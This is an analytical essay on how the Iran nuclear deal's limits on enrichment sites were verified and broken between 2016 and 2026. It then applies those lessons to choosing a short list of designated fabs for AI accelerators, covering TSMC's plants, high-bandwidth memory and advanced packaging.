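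That date was Implementation Day, when most of the sanctions relief began because inspectors had confirmed that Iran had taken the steps required by then. The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) reported that Iran was not enriching uranium at Fordow and had removed all nuclear material from the site. (The agency's later reports on the deal have the same title.) The first wing no longer had any centrifuges, gas pipework or stations. In the second wing, Iran had removed two cascades and disconnected the two intended for isotopes. Of the remaining four, two were idle and two were spinning.

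This first check did not cover the cabling, cabinets, pumps and mounting blocks, because Iran had another year to remove them. Iran finished a day before the deadline. *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on Iran* (Amano, 2017) confirms that inspectors verified the removal on 15 January 2017.

Later inspections found no backsliding. In February 2018 inspectors counted 1,020 centrifuges in the six cascades, six in small isotope experiments and 18 in storage, for a total of exactly 1,044. The IAEA also reported that month that no nuclear material had been at the plant during the reporting period and that inspectors had daily access on request. This is good evidence that enrichment at Fordow had stopped, because inspectors were looking at a known site of limited size and could count the machines one by one.

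### The isotope project

The project at Fordow was to produce purified stable isotopes of xenon and tellurium, which reactors and particle accelerators can turn into radioactive iodine for scans and cancer treatment. Zelenogorsk already made isotopes of both elements. Khlopkov describes a commercial project based on Iran's IR-1 centrifuges that would take several years from the first consultations to the start of production.

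The first steps were small. Engineers began testing IR-1 rotors for isotope work in June 2016, at a workshop that the IAEA monitored. According to the IAEA's report of September 2016, Iran took two centrifuges out of the cascades at Fordow in August, modified them and set them up separately. The experiments of February 2018 still used only six machines, less than 2% of the 348 that the deal allowed for isotopes.

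Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, was still negotiating the conversion with Iran in May 2016, according to *Rosatom*, a report by the Iranian news agency Tasnim. Its fuel subsidiary, TVEL, started work in 2017. Outsiders could not easily follow the progress, because the IAEA's quarterly reports recorded how many centrifuges were in the experiments but not how close the production line was to working. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Fifth Iran Nuclear Deal Report* reasonably complained that the reports should include the state of isotope production.

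Foreign companies also needed protection from sanctions to work at Fordow. The UN Security Council exempted the conversion of the two isotope cascades from its sanctions, and this exemption was to continue even if UN sanctions returned, but it did not cover American sanctions. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and imposed sanctions on Iran's atomic energy organisation that November, but it repeatedly issued waivers so that companies could continue projects of this kind. The Iran Primer's *U.S. Ends Sanctions Waivers for Iran Nuclear Projects* quotes Secretary of State Mike Pompeo as saying that the work would make the facilities "less susceptible to illicit and illegal nuclear uses".

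The waivers were a weak basis for a project that would take years. In May 2019 the administration cut their maximum length from 180 days to 90 and warned that it could revoke them at any time. It renewed them on 31 October 2019, although some Republicans in Congress wanted to block them. Six days later Iran connected a cylinder of uranium gas at Fordow to the two cascades that had been spinning since 2016. Pompeo (2019) then announced in *Secretary Michael R. Pompeo Remarks to the Press (Excerpts)* that the Fordow waiver would end on 15 December.

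TVEL announced on 5 December, ten days before that date, that it was suspending the project. World Nuclear News' *Russia suspends Fordow project in Iran* (2019) reports that TVEL called the project "technologically impossible" for the time being. The enrichment cascades and the isotope cascades were in the same room, and traces of uranium gas in the air and on the equipment would make the isotopes unfit for medical use. TVEL said that before it could resume work, Iran would have to stop and dismantle the cascades enriching uranium and thoroughly clean the room and equipment.

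Iran either had not expected this or had not admitted it. When it restarted enrichment, its atomic energy organisation (AEOI) said that 696 machines would enrich uranium while the other 348 made isotopes. A month later, AEOI's *Mr. Kamalvandi Offers Explanation on Stable Isotopes Project Implementation* (2019) referred to the difficulty of doing both in one hall and reported Rosatom's view that it was not feasible.

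It is hard to know how much the American threat also mattered. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that US pressure had created a difficult environment, and a Russian news agency quoted him as saying that Russia was suspending its part to study the possible consequences of the US measures. TVEL's technical explanation is credible. The hall had presumably contained traces of uranium when TVEL began work in 2017, but now enrichment was going on beside the isotope cascades. Either reason could have been enough to stop the work.

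The IAEA's November 2019 report describes the isotope cascades as unchanged and "to be modified". The agency had recorded them as modified in January 2016, but that referred only to the removal of pipes in preparation for the main modification. Nearly four years is a long time for a project to remain at this stage, though the delay does not prove that it was a pretence. The work had always been scheduled to take several years, and TVEL had been working on it for less than three.

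Iran said afterwards that it could make the isotopes without Russia, according to Iran News Daily's *Tehran Capable of Producing Stable Isotopes Without Moscow*. Talks with Moscow continued, but the following July Iran's ambassador there said the conditions for resuming the work were not in place, according to Interfax's *Iranian ambassador notes absence of conditions to resume stable isotope work*. Work on accelerators and astrophysics seems to have progressed even less. The IAEA's reports of 2016 and 2018 mention only isotope experiments at the plant, though recording physics research was not the agency's job.

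### Should Iran have had to close it?

The Institute for Science and International Security thinks the negotiators should have got the plant closed. In the summary that FDD published, it argues that such a deeply buried plant had no credible civilian purpose and that Iran could start enriching there again relatively quickly, as it regularly threatened to do. On its account, Iran accepted a civilian label and inspections in 2009 to keep a site it valued for weapons, and the converted plant of 2015 would fit the same pattern.

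In January 2017 the US energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, who had negotiated the technical terms with Salehi, said the deal was working (Moniz 2017). He stressed that the equipment from Fordow would stay under IAEA monitoring and that Iran was still at least a year from having enough material for a bomb. The Arms Control Association argued that the conversion served American interests because it made the plant harder to misuse. The Trump administration, although it had left the deal, renewed the waivers in October 2019 on the grounds that they would help prevent Iran from "reconstituting sites for proliferation-sensitive purposes".

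Both sides have a good case, partly because they are talking about different periods. While Iran kept to the deal, the converted Fordow produced no enriched uranium, so closing it would not have reduced Iran's output. The Institute's objection is about what would remain at the plant if Iran stopped complying. The archive strengthens that objection by making Iran's civilian account of the plant harder to believe. But Israel seized the documents three years after the negotiations, so they cannot show that the negotiators ignored evidence they had.

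If Iran had closed Fordow by removing every centrifuge, it could still have reinstalled them later in the same hall, 80 metres underground. That would have taken longer than restarting machines already in place, so this kind of closure would have had some value. Making the hall unusable would have required demolishing it or filling it in. If Khlopkov is right about how strongly Iran resisted losing the plant, demanding this might well have ended the talks, and Iran would then have kept about 2,700 centrifuges at Fordow with no new limits on their use.

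Keeping the four cascades that had no part in the isotope project is harder to justify than keeping the research centre. Iran could have sent those 696 machines to Natanz and still had its centre, its Russian partner and its 348 isotope centrifuges. Under the same deal, Iran filled the openings in the core vessel of its unfinished Arak reactor with concrete. At the Natanz pilot plant, it removed the rotors from one cascade and injected epoxy resin into the pipes. It did not have to disable the machines it kept at Fordow in any similar way. The deal's text does not explain the difference, but the most likely reason is that Iran would not have agreed to more.

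## Did the site limits hold?

For almost four years, from January 2016 to November 2019, Iran kept to the limits on where it could enrich uranium. It then openly broke them by restarting enrichment at Fordow, and three years later it was producing uranium enriched to 60% there. In June 2025 it announced another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants that month, and inspectors have not returned to them.

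### Compliance until 2019

President Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions over the following months. Iran did not retaliate at first. In November 2018, a week after Washington reinstated its nuclear sanctions, the IAEA again found Iran's enrichment to be within the agreed limits. Iranian state media counted this as the agency's 13th such confirmation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), reports and statements from the UN, the EU, the IAEA and the remaining participants indicated until July 2019 that Iran was meeting its obligations. (Iran had twice held more heavy water, which some reactors use, than the 130 tonnes allowed, but this had nothing to do with where it enriched.)

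The deal gave Iran an argument for ceasing to comply. In paragraph 26 of the main text, Iran stated that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". President Hassan Rouhani cited this paragraph on 8 May 2019, when he announced that Iran would reduce its compliance. Britain, France and Germany rejected the argument, although the US government has said that the deal allowed Iran to respond this way. On Iran's reading, the 15-year site limits lasted only as long as the sanctions relief.

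Iran broke the limits in steps about 60 days apart. It exceeded the limits on its uranium stockpile and enrichment level in July 2019, stopped observing the limits on centrifuge research in September, and broke the limits on Fordow in the fourth step.

### The restart at Fordow

Rouhani announced on 5 November 2019 that Iran would resume enriching uranium at Fordow. The same day, Iran wrote to the IAEA (2019) asking for inspectors to be at the plant the next day. On 6 November, Iran's atomic energy organisation said that 696 of Fordow's 1,044 centrifuges would enrich uranium to up to 4.5%. Enrichment began on 9 November, four days after Rouhani's announcement.

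Iran could move this fast because two of the cascades were already spinning and only needed gas.

The immediate effect on breakout time was small. Davenport (2019), in *Iran Newly Breaches Nuclear Deal*, estimates that the 696 machines added about 15% to Iran's enrichment capacity. At 0.9 SWU each per year, they would do 626 SWU a year, so on their own they would have needed about eight years to make enough material for one bomb from natural uranium. Rouhani offered to return to compliance if the other parties found a way to lift sanctions on Iran's oil and metal exports and ease banking transactions.

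Iran could have switched the machines off again and removed the uranium. But Albright and Stricker (2019), in *Iran Commits Multiple Violations of the Nuclear Deal, Several Non-Reversible*, warned that several breaches in the IAEA's November report could not be fully undone. One likely reason is that Iran was also running advanced centrifuges at Natanz, and its engineers would keep what they learned even if Iran later dismantled those centrifuges.

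### Sabotage and higher enrichment

In July 2020 a fire wrecked a building at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power to the underground enrichment plant there and damaged many of its centrifuges. Iran called both incidents sabotage and blamed Israel for the second.

Iran lost equipment and time in the attacks, but they did not bring it closer to compliance. After the fire, Iran said it would build a replacement for the assembly building inside the mountains near Natanz. Within a week of the explosion, it began enriching uranium to 60% at the Natanz pilot plant.

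Iran had already enriched uranium beyond 4.5% at Fordow. Its parliament passed a law ordering enrichment to 20% in December 2020, after the killing of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, and Fordow began enriching to that level on 4 January 2021. It began enriching to 60% in November 2022.

Uranium already enriched to 60% needs very little further work to reach 90%. The formula for separative work gives about 56 SWU to make 25 kilograms of 90% uranium from it if the waste is left at 20%, roughly 1% of the work needed from natural uranium. A state with enough 60% material could therefore do the remaining enrichment at a very small plant, which makes it more important to know about every plant in the country.

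Inspectors were becoming less able to tell whether Iran was enriching uranium at undeclared sites. In February 2021 Iran stopped the extra monitoring it had accepted under the deal, including the IAEA's broader access to places where Iran had not declared nuclear material. It agreed to keep the agency's cameras running for a time and store the recordings. In June 2021 an attack on a workshop at Karaj, where Iran made centrifuge parts, destroyed or damaged some of the cameras, and the IAEA could not replace them until December. In June 2022 the IAEA's board passed a resolution criticising Iran, and Iran had the agency remove all the surveillance equipment it had installed for the deal. The agency says it can no longer establish how many centrifuges Iran has made since then.

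Inspectors still visited Natanz and Fordow under Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement. In early 2023 they found that Iran was operating two cascades at Fordow differently from how it had declared. They also found uranium particles enriched to as much as 83.7%, close to weapons grade. Iran said these came from unintended fluctuations in the enrichment process. The IAEA later considered the question resolved, and Iran agreed to more frequent and intensive checks at the plant. A brief rise above 60% can leave a few such particles without producing any usable amount of material, so they are weak evidence of an attempt to make a bomb. But they show that inspectors at a known plant could detect quite small departures from Iran's declarations.

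### Fordow's new machines

Between the IAEA's reports of May and August 2024, Iran installed eight more cascades of IR-6 centrifuges at Fordow, for a total of ten. The IR-6 is much more productive than the IR-1 that Iran used there before the deal.

Albright, Faragasso and Stricker (2024), in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, estimate how long Fordow alone would then have needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, which they take to be 25 kilograms. The time depends mainly on what Iran fed into the centrifuges.

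| Uranium fed into the centrifuges at Fordow | Time to make enough for one bomb |
|---|---|
| Natural uranium | About five and a half months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 5% | About a month and a half |
| Iran's stocks of 20% and 60% uranium | Days |

With only the 1,044 IR-1 machines that the deal left at Fordow, Iran would have needed more than five years starting from natural uranium. The estimate of a few days assumes that Iran had planned carefully and moved all of its 20% and 60% uranium to Fordow beforehand, but it reportedly stored most of that material at Isfahan at the time. All three figures are estimates of what Iran could have done, and inspectors reported no weapons-grade production.

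In December 2024 Iran began feeding 20% uranium instead of 5% into two of the IR-6 cascades at Fordow. This raised the plant's output of 60% uranium nearly seven-fold, to about 32 kilograms a month, according to Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2025), in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*. By February 2025 Iran had 275 kilograms of 60% uranium. Albright et al. calculate that Fordow could have turned this into enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in less than a week and for seven in three weeks. Iran was using up its 20% uranium much faster than it made more, so it could have kept up the higher output for only about six months.

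### The Isfahan plant and the strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, for the first time since 2005. The finding concerned uranium particles at undeclared sites, which Iran had not credibly explained, rather than the enrichment at Fordow. The same day, Iran announced that it would open a new enrichment plant "in a secure location" and replace the old machines at Fordow with IR-6s. In a letter to the agency, Iran named the new site the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant and said inspectors could examine its design information there.

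The Natanz-only rule still had more than five years to run, and the deal did not allow Iran to enrich uranium at Isfahan or install centrifuges there to do so. Inspectors planned to visit the Isfahan plant on 13 June but cancelled because Israel began bombing Iran that day. They have never seen the plant, and Iran says the attacks hit it too.

By November 2026 the IAEA still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*, reports that diplomats suspect it lies in a tunnel network at Isfahan where Iran stores uranium enriched to 60%. A diplomat quoted in Infobae's *La agencia atómica de la ONU instó a Irán* (2026) said inspectors did not know when Iran started the plant or what condition it was in. It may have been a finished centrifuge hall or little more than an empty tunnel.

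Iran might have built much of the plant without telling anyone. In February 2021 it had again stopped applying the newer rule on early reporting of nuclear plants. Inspectors were visiting Iran's known plants almost every day before the strikes, but they learned the name of this one from Iran's letter.

The United States joined the attacks on 21 June. Ynet's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock is 'long overdue', IAEA report says* reports that the strikes destroyed one of the three enrichment plants then operating (two at Natanz and one at Fordow) and at least badly damaged the others. Fordow's depth did not prevent serious damage, although nobody outside Iran has been able to inspect the halls. Keeping enrichment at a few known sites had made it easier to monitor but also easier to bomb, and a small number of designated chip fabs would face the same danger.

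The strikes also ended most inspection. The IAEA withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June, and Iran passed a law on 2 July suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but Iran declared the agreement void in November. By then inspectors had visited some of the 13 nuclear facilities unaffected by the attacks, but none of the seven affected facilities.

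The IAEA's last estimate put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kilograms just before the bombing. By the agency's measure, that would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Under its guidelines, the agency should verify such material every month.

### The war since February 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA stopped almost all of its remaining inspections. The US director of national intelligence testified in March that Iran had not resumed enrichment since the 2025 strikes, and Iran said the same, but the IAEA has not been able to check this.

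On 9 September the agency's board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* says the referral is unlikely to lead to action, because Russia and China can veto any action. Iran and the agency also disagree about how inspections could restart. Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026) reported in August that Iran's atomic chief insists on a protocol for inspecting bombed sites in wartime. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said that no new protocol is needed.

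Grossi reported on 13 November that the IAEA cannot rule out that Iran has diverted declared nuclear material, but he did not report any diversion. Inspectors can no longer verify 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched material, according to the Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms of the uranium enriched to 60% survives at a single site.

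Reports differ on whether the enrichment plants have been hit again in the 2026 war. Infobae says the facilities bombed in 2025 were struck a second time. Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) says only that nuclear facilities have been hit during the war, without naming them.

The best evidence concerns Natanz. On 2 March, Grossi said there was no indication of damage to nuclear sites. A day later the IAEA corrected this after examining satellite images, which showed new damage to the entrance buildings of the underground enrichment plant. JNS's *IAEA detects fresh damage to Iran's Natanz nuclear facility* quotes the agency as detecting "no additional impact" on the plant itself. So at least part of the Natanz site has suffered new damage. The claim that all the same plants were struck again remains unconfirmed, and the agency's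 statement of early March cannot rule out later strikes on Fordow, Isfahan or the rest of Natanz. (Iran accused the United States in July of hitting Darkhovin, but that is an unfinished power station, not an enrichment plant.)

Trump said in November that the United States would "absolutely hit" Pickaxe Mountain, a fortified underground complex near Natanz, if it resumed strikes, but that it had not seen any real activity there (Rai 2026, *US could hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume*). If Iran ever enriches uranium there, diplomats may have to argue about whether a rule naming "Natanz" covers the mountain next to it.

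### Where Iran might enrich under a new deal

The proposals reported up to the end of November 2026 do not name a place in Iran where enrichment could continue. In February, before the war, American negotiators instead demanded that Iran dismantle Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, according to i24NEWS's *Iran to propose to US a temporary halt to uranium enrichment*. Iran was preparing a counter-offer to suspend most nuclear activity for three to five years and then join a regional consortium, while keeping enrichment of up to 1.5% for medical research.

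In 2025 the United States floated an earlier version of the consortium that would have put all enrichment outside Iran. Ben Ari reports in *Iranian officials say Tehran may suspend or shut down nuclear program* that Iranian officials preferred this to shutting down the programme. It would be a stricter site rule than the JCPOA's, and inspectors would not have to distinguish permitted from forbidden enrichment in Iran.

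The dismantling of key sites was still one of four main issues in June, along with enrichment limits, the uranium stock and snap inspections, according to Ynet's *US-Iran talks narrowed to four nuclear issues before attacks* (2026). In November, the Saudi channel Al Arabiya reported that Washington had accepted a proposal from Pakistan and Qatar for enrichment to 3.67% on Iranian soil, according to Weiss's *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran* (2026). The unconfirmed report suggested a return to something like the old arrangement, but it did not name a plant. If Iran also had to dismantle its three main sites, the parties would have to agree on a new site for enrichment.

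An agreement does not look close. Iran sent the United States a nuclear proposal through Qatar in early November but would discuss it only after Washington met seven demands, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026). Neither side has published the proposal. On 29 November Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said there had been no new developments in the talks, according to Yeni Şafak's *Araghchi*.

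### Why the limits failed

Iran is a single case, and its site limits were agreed together with caps, inspections and sanctions relief, so their separate effects can't be isolated. The case shows that inspectors were able to check a site rule for almost four years, and it shows how quickly a converted plant returned to its old use, but not how often such rules fail or what Iran would have done if the United States had stayed in the deal.

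There is little evidence that the rule failed technically, with Iran enriching uranium at Fordow or another site without inspectors noticing. The IAEA reported no such secret enrichment while the full inspection arrangements were in force. From 2019 onwards it did find uranium particles at three undeclared places, but these raised questions about past nuclear work and did not reveal an enrichment plant. This record is evidence that the rule worked but does not prove it, because a secret plant that nobody has found would leave the same record.

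The Isfahan plant shows that the ban on enrichment elsewhere was weak because it depended on Iran's continued consent to inspection, which Iran could withdraw with one letter. After February 2021 inspectors could still count the machines at Natanz and Fordow, but they could not say how many more Iran had made or where it had put them. A designated list of fabs would have the same weakness if a government could end inspections everywhere else while keeping the listed fabs open to inspectors.

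The collapse of the bargain explains the timing of Iran's violations much better. Iran observed the site limits for 28 months while the United States was in the deal and for another 18 months after it left. Iran then broke them in announced steps, which it offered to reverse in return for sanctions relief. This doesn't prove Iran would have complied for 15 years. Someone who believes Iran always wanted a weapons option can reasonably say the American withdrawal gave it an excuse.

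Lost sanctions relief also explains the later breaches less well than the first ones. Enrichment to 20% followed an assassination, and enrichment to 60% followed sabotage. After critical resolutions by the IAEA's board, Iran removed the cameras in 2022 and started up more advanced centrifuges in 2024. By then it was using its nuclear programme to respond to almost any kind of pressure, and restoring the original bargain might not have stopped the breaches.

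The centrifuges that Iran kept at Fordow let it start enriching uranium there only four days after the announcement, but they contributed much less to the site's later capacity. At 0.9 SWU a year each, all 1,044 would provide about 940 SWU a year. The 2024 estimate of five and a half months from natural uranium implies a capacity of roughly 9,000 to 11,000 SWU a year, so the new IR-6 machines must have supplied about nine-tenths of it.

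Removing equipment did not keep the plant from enriching uranium for long either. By August 2024 all sixteen of its cascade positions were full, six with IR-1s and ten with IR-6s, so Iran must have refilled the wing it had stripped. It installed the last eight cascades, about 1,300 machines, in roughly three months, although it may have started on the pipes and power supply earlier. Removing every centrifuge in 2016 would therefore probably have delayed a restart by months, a short time compared with the five and a half years between the restart and the strikes.

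(The old machines would not have been harmless in 2025. With enough 60% uranium to feed them, the 1,044 IR-1s could on paper have done the last 56 SWU of work for a bomb in about three weeks.)

The rule did at least make the breach obvious in November 2019, because any enrichment at Fordow was a violation. The IAEA informed its board and the Security Council before enrichment had begun. This was an easy test, since Iran wanted the breach to be seen and had invited the inspectors itself. The limit on Iran's uranium stock was not much harder to judge that month, when *Iran Adds to Breaches of Nuclear Deal with Enrichment Push* (Murphy, 2019) put the stock at 372.3 kilograms against a permitted 202.8.

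The response was slow even though the evidence was clear. The deal's dispute procedure could have restored UN sanctions in about 65 days. Britain, France and Germany started it in January 2020 but did not take it to the Security Council, saying later that they had tried to resolve the matter in good faith. The United States tried to restore the sanctions itself in August 2020, but most Council members held that it had lost that right by leaving the deal. The three European governments went to the Council on 28 August 2025, two months after the bombing. The sanctions returned 30 days later, almost six years after Iran restarted Fordow, though Russia, China and Iran dispute that this was lawful.

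## Which fabs would be on the list, and what are the risks of a short one?

The JCPOA limited uranium enrichment to one of Iran's two enrichment plants. The designated fabs for AI accelerators would come from about a dozen sites that run leading-edge processes. Two of these sites, both owned by TSMC, already make most of the world's AI accelerators. TSMC is a Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by other firms, including Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs and Google's TPUs. The list could therefore be very short, which would make inspectors' work easier but leave every buyer dependent on one or two sites.

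### The fabs that make accelerators now

Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing process with a length in nanometres (nm), though the number no longer measures any part of the chip. A smaller number means a newer process. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* lists Google's TPUv6 and Amazon's Trainium2 as using 5 nm processes, and AMD's MI350 and Google's TPUv7 as using 3 nm. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs use a 4 nm process, which TSMC counts as part of its 5 nm generation, according to Heise's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*. Nvidia's newest GPU, Rubin, uses 3 nm.

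Epoch AI's model of chip supply gives TSMC 85% to 95% of the world's capacity at 5 nm and below. Epoch estimates that the company processed about 1.3 million 3 nm wafers and 2.2 million 5 nm wafers in 2025. Most of them presumably came from Fab 18 in Tainan, in southern Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (2026) counts four production buildings there for each of the two processes (TSMC calls the buildings "phases"). TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) describes Fab 18 as the company's primary base for 3 nm and puts TSMC's total 3 nm capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026.

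| Site | Most advanced processes, late 2026 | Accelerators made there |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC Fab 18, Tainan | 5 nm and 3 nm | Most of the world's supply |
| TSMC Fab 21, Phoenix, Arizona | 4 nm | Some, including Nvidia's Blackwell |
| TSMC Fab 20, Hsinchu, and Fab 22, Kaohsiung | 2 nm | Few so far |
| Samsung, Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek, South Korea | 5 nm to 2 nm | Small numbers |
| Intel, Arizona, Oregon and Ireland | Intel's own equivalents | Hardly any |
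| SMIC, Shanghai | 7 nm class | Huawei's Ascend |

Samsung and Intel have the machines to make accelerators but few customers for them. Samsung makes accelerators for the Korean firm Rebellions, among others, and in 2025 Tesla ordered an AI chip from it, to be made at its new fab in Taylor, Texas. According to Tom's Hardware, Intel's Fab 52 in Arizona should reach about 40,000 wafers a month at full capacity. But Intel uses its best processes mainly for its own PC and server processors, and it hired TSMC to make its Gaudi 3 accelerator.

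A market analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) said in October 2026 that "every leading AI chip" still ran through TSMC's factories. This is nearly true of American designs but leaves out China. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes accelerators for Huawei on a 7 nm-class process without EUV machines, which export controls keep out of the country. Firms linked to Huawei have reportedly also been building fabs in Shenzhen. China's output is still modest. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports an estimate that US rules would let Chinese buyers import just under a million of Nvidia's H200 GPUs, more than twice the number of comparable accelerators that Chinese fabs would make in 2026.

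SMIC also affects where the list's cutoff should fall. A rule that applied only at 5 nm and below would leave China's accelerators unregulated, which no other party would accept. A 7 nm cutoff would also cover TSMC's older lines in Taichung, which nobody would call leading-edge today. It would still exclude TSMC's plant in Nanjing, where the newest process is 12 nm, according to the market research firm TrendForce.

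### How much of each process goes to accelerators

AI chips take most of TSMC's 3 nm output, and their share is growing. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates it at just under 60% for 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* forecasts 86% for 2027. These figures come from a private model and cover all AI demand, which probably includes some CPUs and networking chips. But the upward trend is hard to doubt, since TSMC itself says it will ship 11 times as many wafers for accelerators in 2026 as in 2022.

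There seems to be no comparable public estimate for 5 nm or 2 nm. TSMC reports only a broad category called high-performance computing, which includes ordinary PC and server processors. That category brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026). The 2 nm lines probably started with phone chips, but AMD has announced accelerators with 2 nm dies. In *Apple-TSMC*, SemiAnalysis expects Apple's share of TSMC's newest process to fall from nearly 100% at 3 nm to under 50% at 2 nm as accelerators take up capacity.

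If SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2027 is right, accelerators and other AI chips will fill nearly three and a half of Fab 18's four 3 nm buildings, leaving very little 3 nm capacity to bar from making them. Negotiators could then either list almost all 3 nm capacity or accept a large cut in planned production.

### Memory and packaging

Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in large quantities, though the Chinese firm CXMT is trying to join them. SK Hynix makes it in South Korea, at Icheon and Cheongju. Samsung's main memory fabs are also in South Korea, and Micron has plants in Japan and Taiwan. Nearly all HBM goes into accelerators, but the same lines also make ordinary memory for phones and PCs, so a memory fab raises the same difficulty as a processor fab.

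Advanced packaging is more specialised. TSMC's main technique for accelerators is CoWoS. The company runs 11 advanced packaging plants in Taiwan, at Hsinchu, Tainan, Longtan, Taichung, Zhunan and Chiayi. Demand exceeds their capacity, and TrendForce's *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity* (2026) reports that orders are spilling over to Intel and two packaging specialists, SPIL and Amkor. Epoch AI concluded that packaging and HBM limited accelerator production in 2025 more than the supply of processor dies did.

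The packaging bottleneck that makes a site rule attractive may not last. TSMC expects its CoWoS capacity to grow by 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, which compounds to about nineteenfold. Its AP8 plant in Tainan is a converted LCD factory, and Tom's Hardware expects it to handle more than 40,000 wafers a month by late 2026. If a firm can turn a screen factory into one of the world's largest packaging plants, inspectors would have to watch many more buildings than they would for processor fabs.

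### Two published counts

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes a draft treaty with notes on the chip supply chain. According to the notes, most AI chips are made on versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, which probably only two or three plants support. That is correct if "plant" means a site, since the process runs at Tainan and Phoenix. If each building counts separately, there are five plants, four in Tainan and one in Phoenix.

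The claim about most AI chips is ageing faster. In the third quarter of 2026, 3 nm chips brought in 33% of TSMC's sales and 5 nm chips 28%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*. TSMC is converting 5 nm tools to 3 nm. For now this doesn't lengthen the list, because Fab 18 runs both processes. But TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) announced three more 3 nm fabs, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. (Tom's Hardware lists construction in Japan as stalled, while the company said in July that its plan was going well.)

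*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a larger figure of fewer than 20 fabrication facilities needed to produce AI chips. That is easily correct if each site counts as one facility. TSMC has four sites at 5 nm and below, and Samsung, Intel, SMIC and TSMC's 7 nm lines bring the total to about a dozen. If each building counts separately, TSMC alone has 14, including two in Kaohsiung that were due to start production in the second half of 2026, and the other firms bring the total to at least 20. If HBM and packaging facilities also count as necessary, 20 is much too low.

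Both numbers will change. Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026) reports that TSMC has 20 fabs under construction, 13 of them in Taiwan, though some of these are packaging plants. TSMC is building a new site in Taichung for its next process, A14, which it plans to put into volume production in 2028. A list written in 2026 that named only Fab 18 would, by 2029, exclude every fab with TSMC's best processes. The Natanz-only rule did not have this problem, because Iran could install newer centrifuges in the same halls. Governments that wanted to slow AI might welcome a list that held accelerators at 3 nm. Other governments would want to amend it every few years, and each amendment would reopen the argument over who gets a fab.

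### What should the list name?

An agreement could name whole sites, single buildings, production lines or packaging plants. These options are easiest to compare for TSMC, because its plants at 5 nm and below are the best documented. Suppose the parties wanted TSMC to make accelerators only in Tainan.

| What the list names | Allowed | Barred | What could slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | Fab 18 | 3 other sites | Growth inside Fab 18, where all eight buildings could switch to accelerators |
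| Buildings | The four 3 nm buildings at Fab 18 | 10 other buildings | Accelerator wafers that pass through a barred building for some steps |
| Lines | No stable number | No stable number | Accelerators made with shared or newly converted tools |
| Packaging plants | AP8 | 10 other TSMC plants and those of other firms | Unpackaged dies in storage, and accelerators that need no advanced packaging |
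| A fab paired with a packager | Fab 18 with AP8 | 3 sites and 10 packaging plants | Chips from a barred fab that need no advanced packaging |

Individual production lines are the worst choice for the list because their tools can be reassigned. The 3 nm process reuses 85% to 90% of the tools for 5 nm, and TSMC told investors in July that it shares capacity flexibly among its 7, 5 and 3 nm processes. Inspectors could record which tools belonged to the permitted line and find a different arrangement a month later.

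Listing individual buildings would conflict with how TSMC makes chips, even though buildings have clear boundaries. The Decoder reports that TSMC already sends wafers to other fabs for certain layers when 3 nm capacity runs short. The company also runs its large fabs through a single control system, with standard recipes and tool settings, so that it can move production between them more easily. A rule that confined accelerator production to one building would forbid this ordinary practice, and inspectors would have to decide whether sending a wafer to a neighboring fab for two days broke the rule.

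The remaining option is to list the site, where inspectors can check what crosses the fence. They would have to count more inside it, since Fab 18 also makes large numbers of phone chips. The boundary would also need a precise definition, since parties could dispute whether "Natanz" includes the mountain next to it. TSMC (2025) publishes the street addresses of its plants. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on finer detail under START I, a 1991 treaty on nuclear missiles, when they exchanged coordinates and site diagrams.

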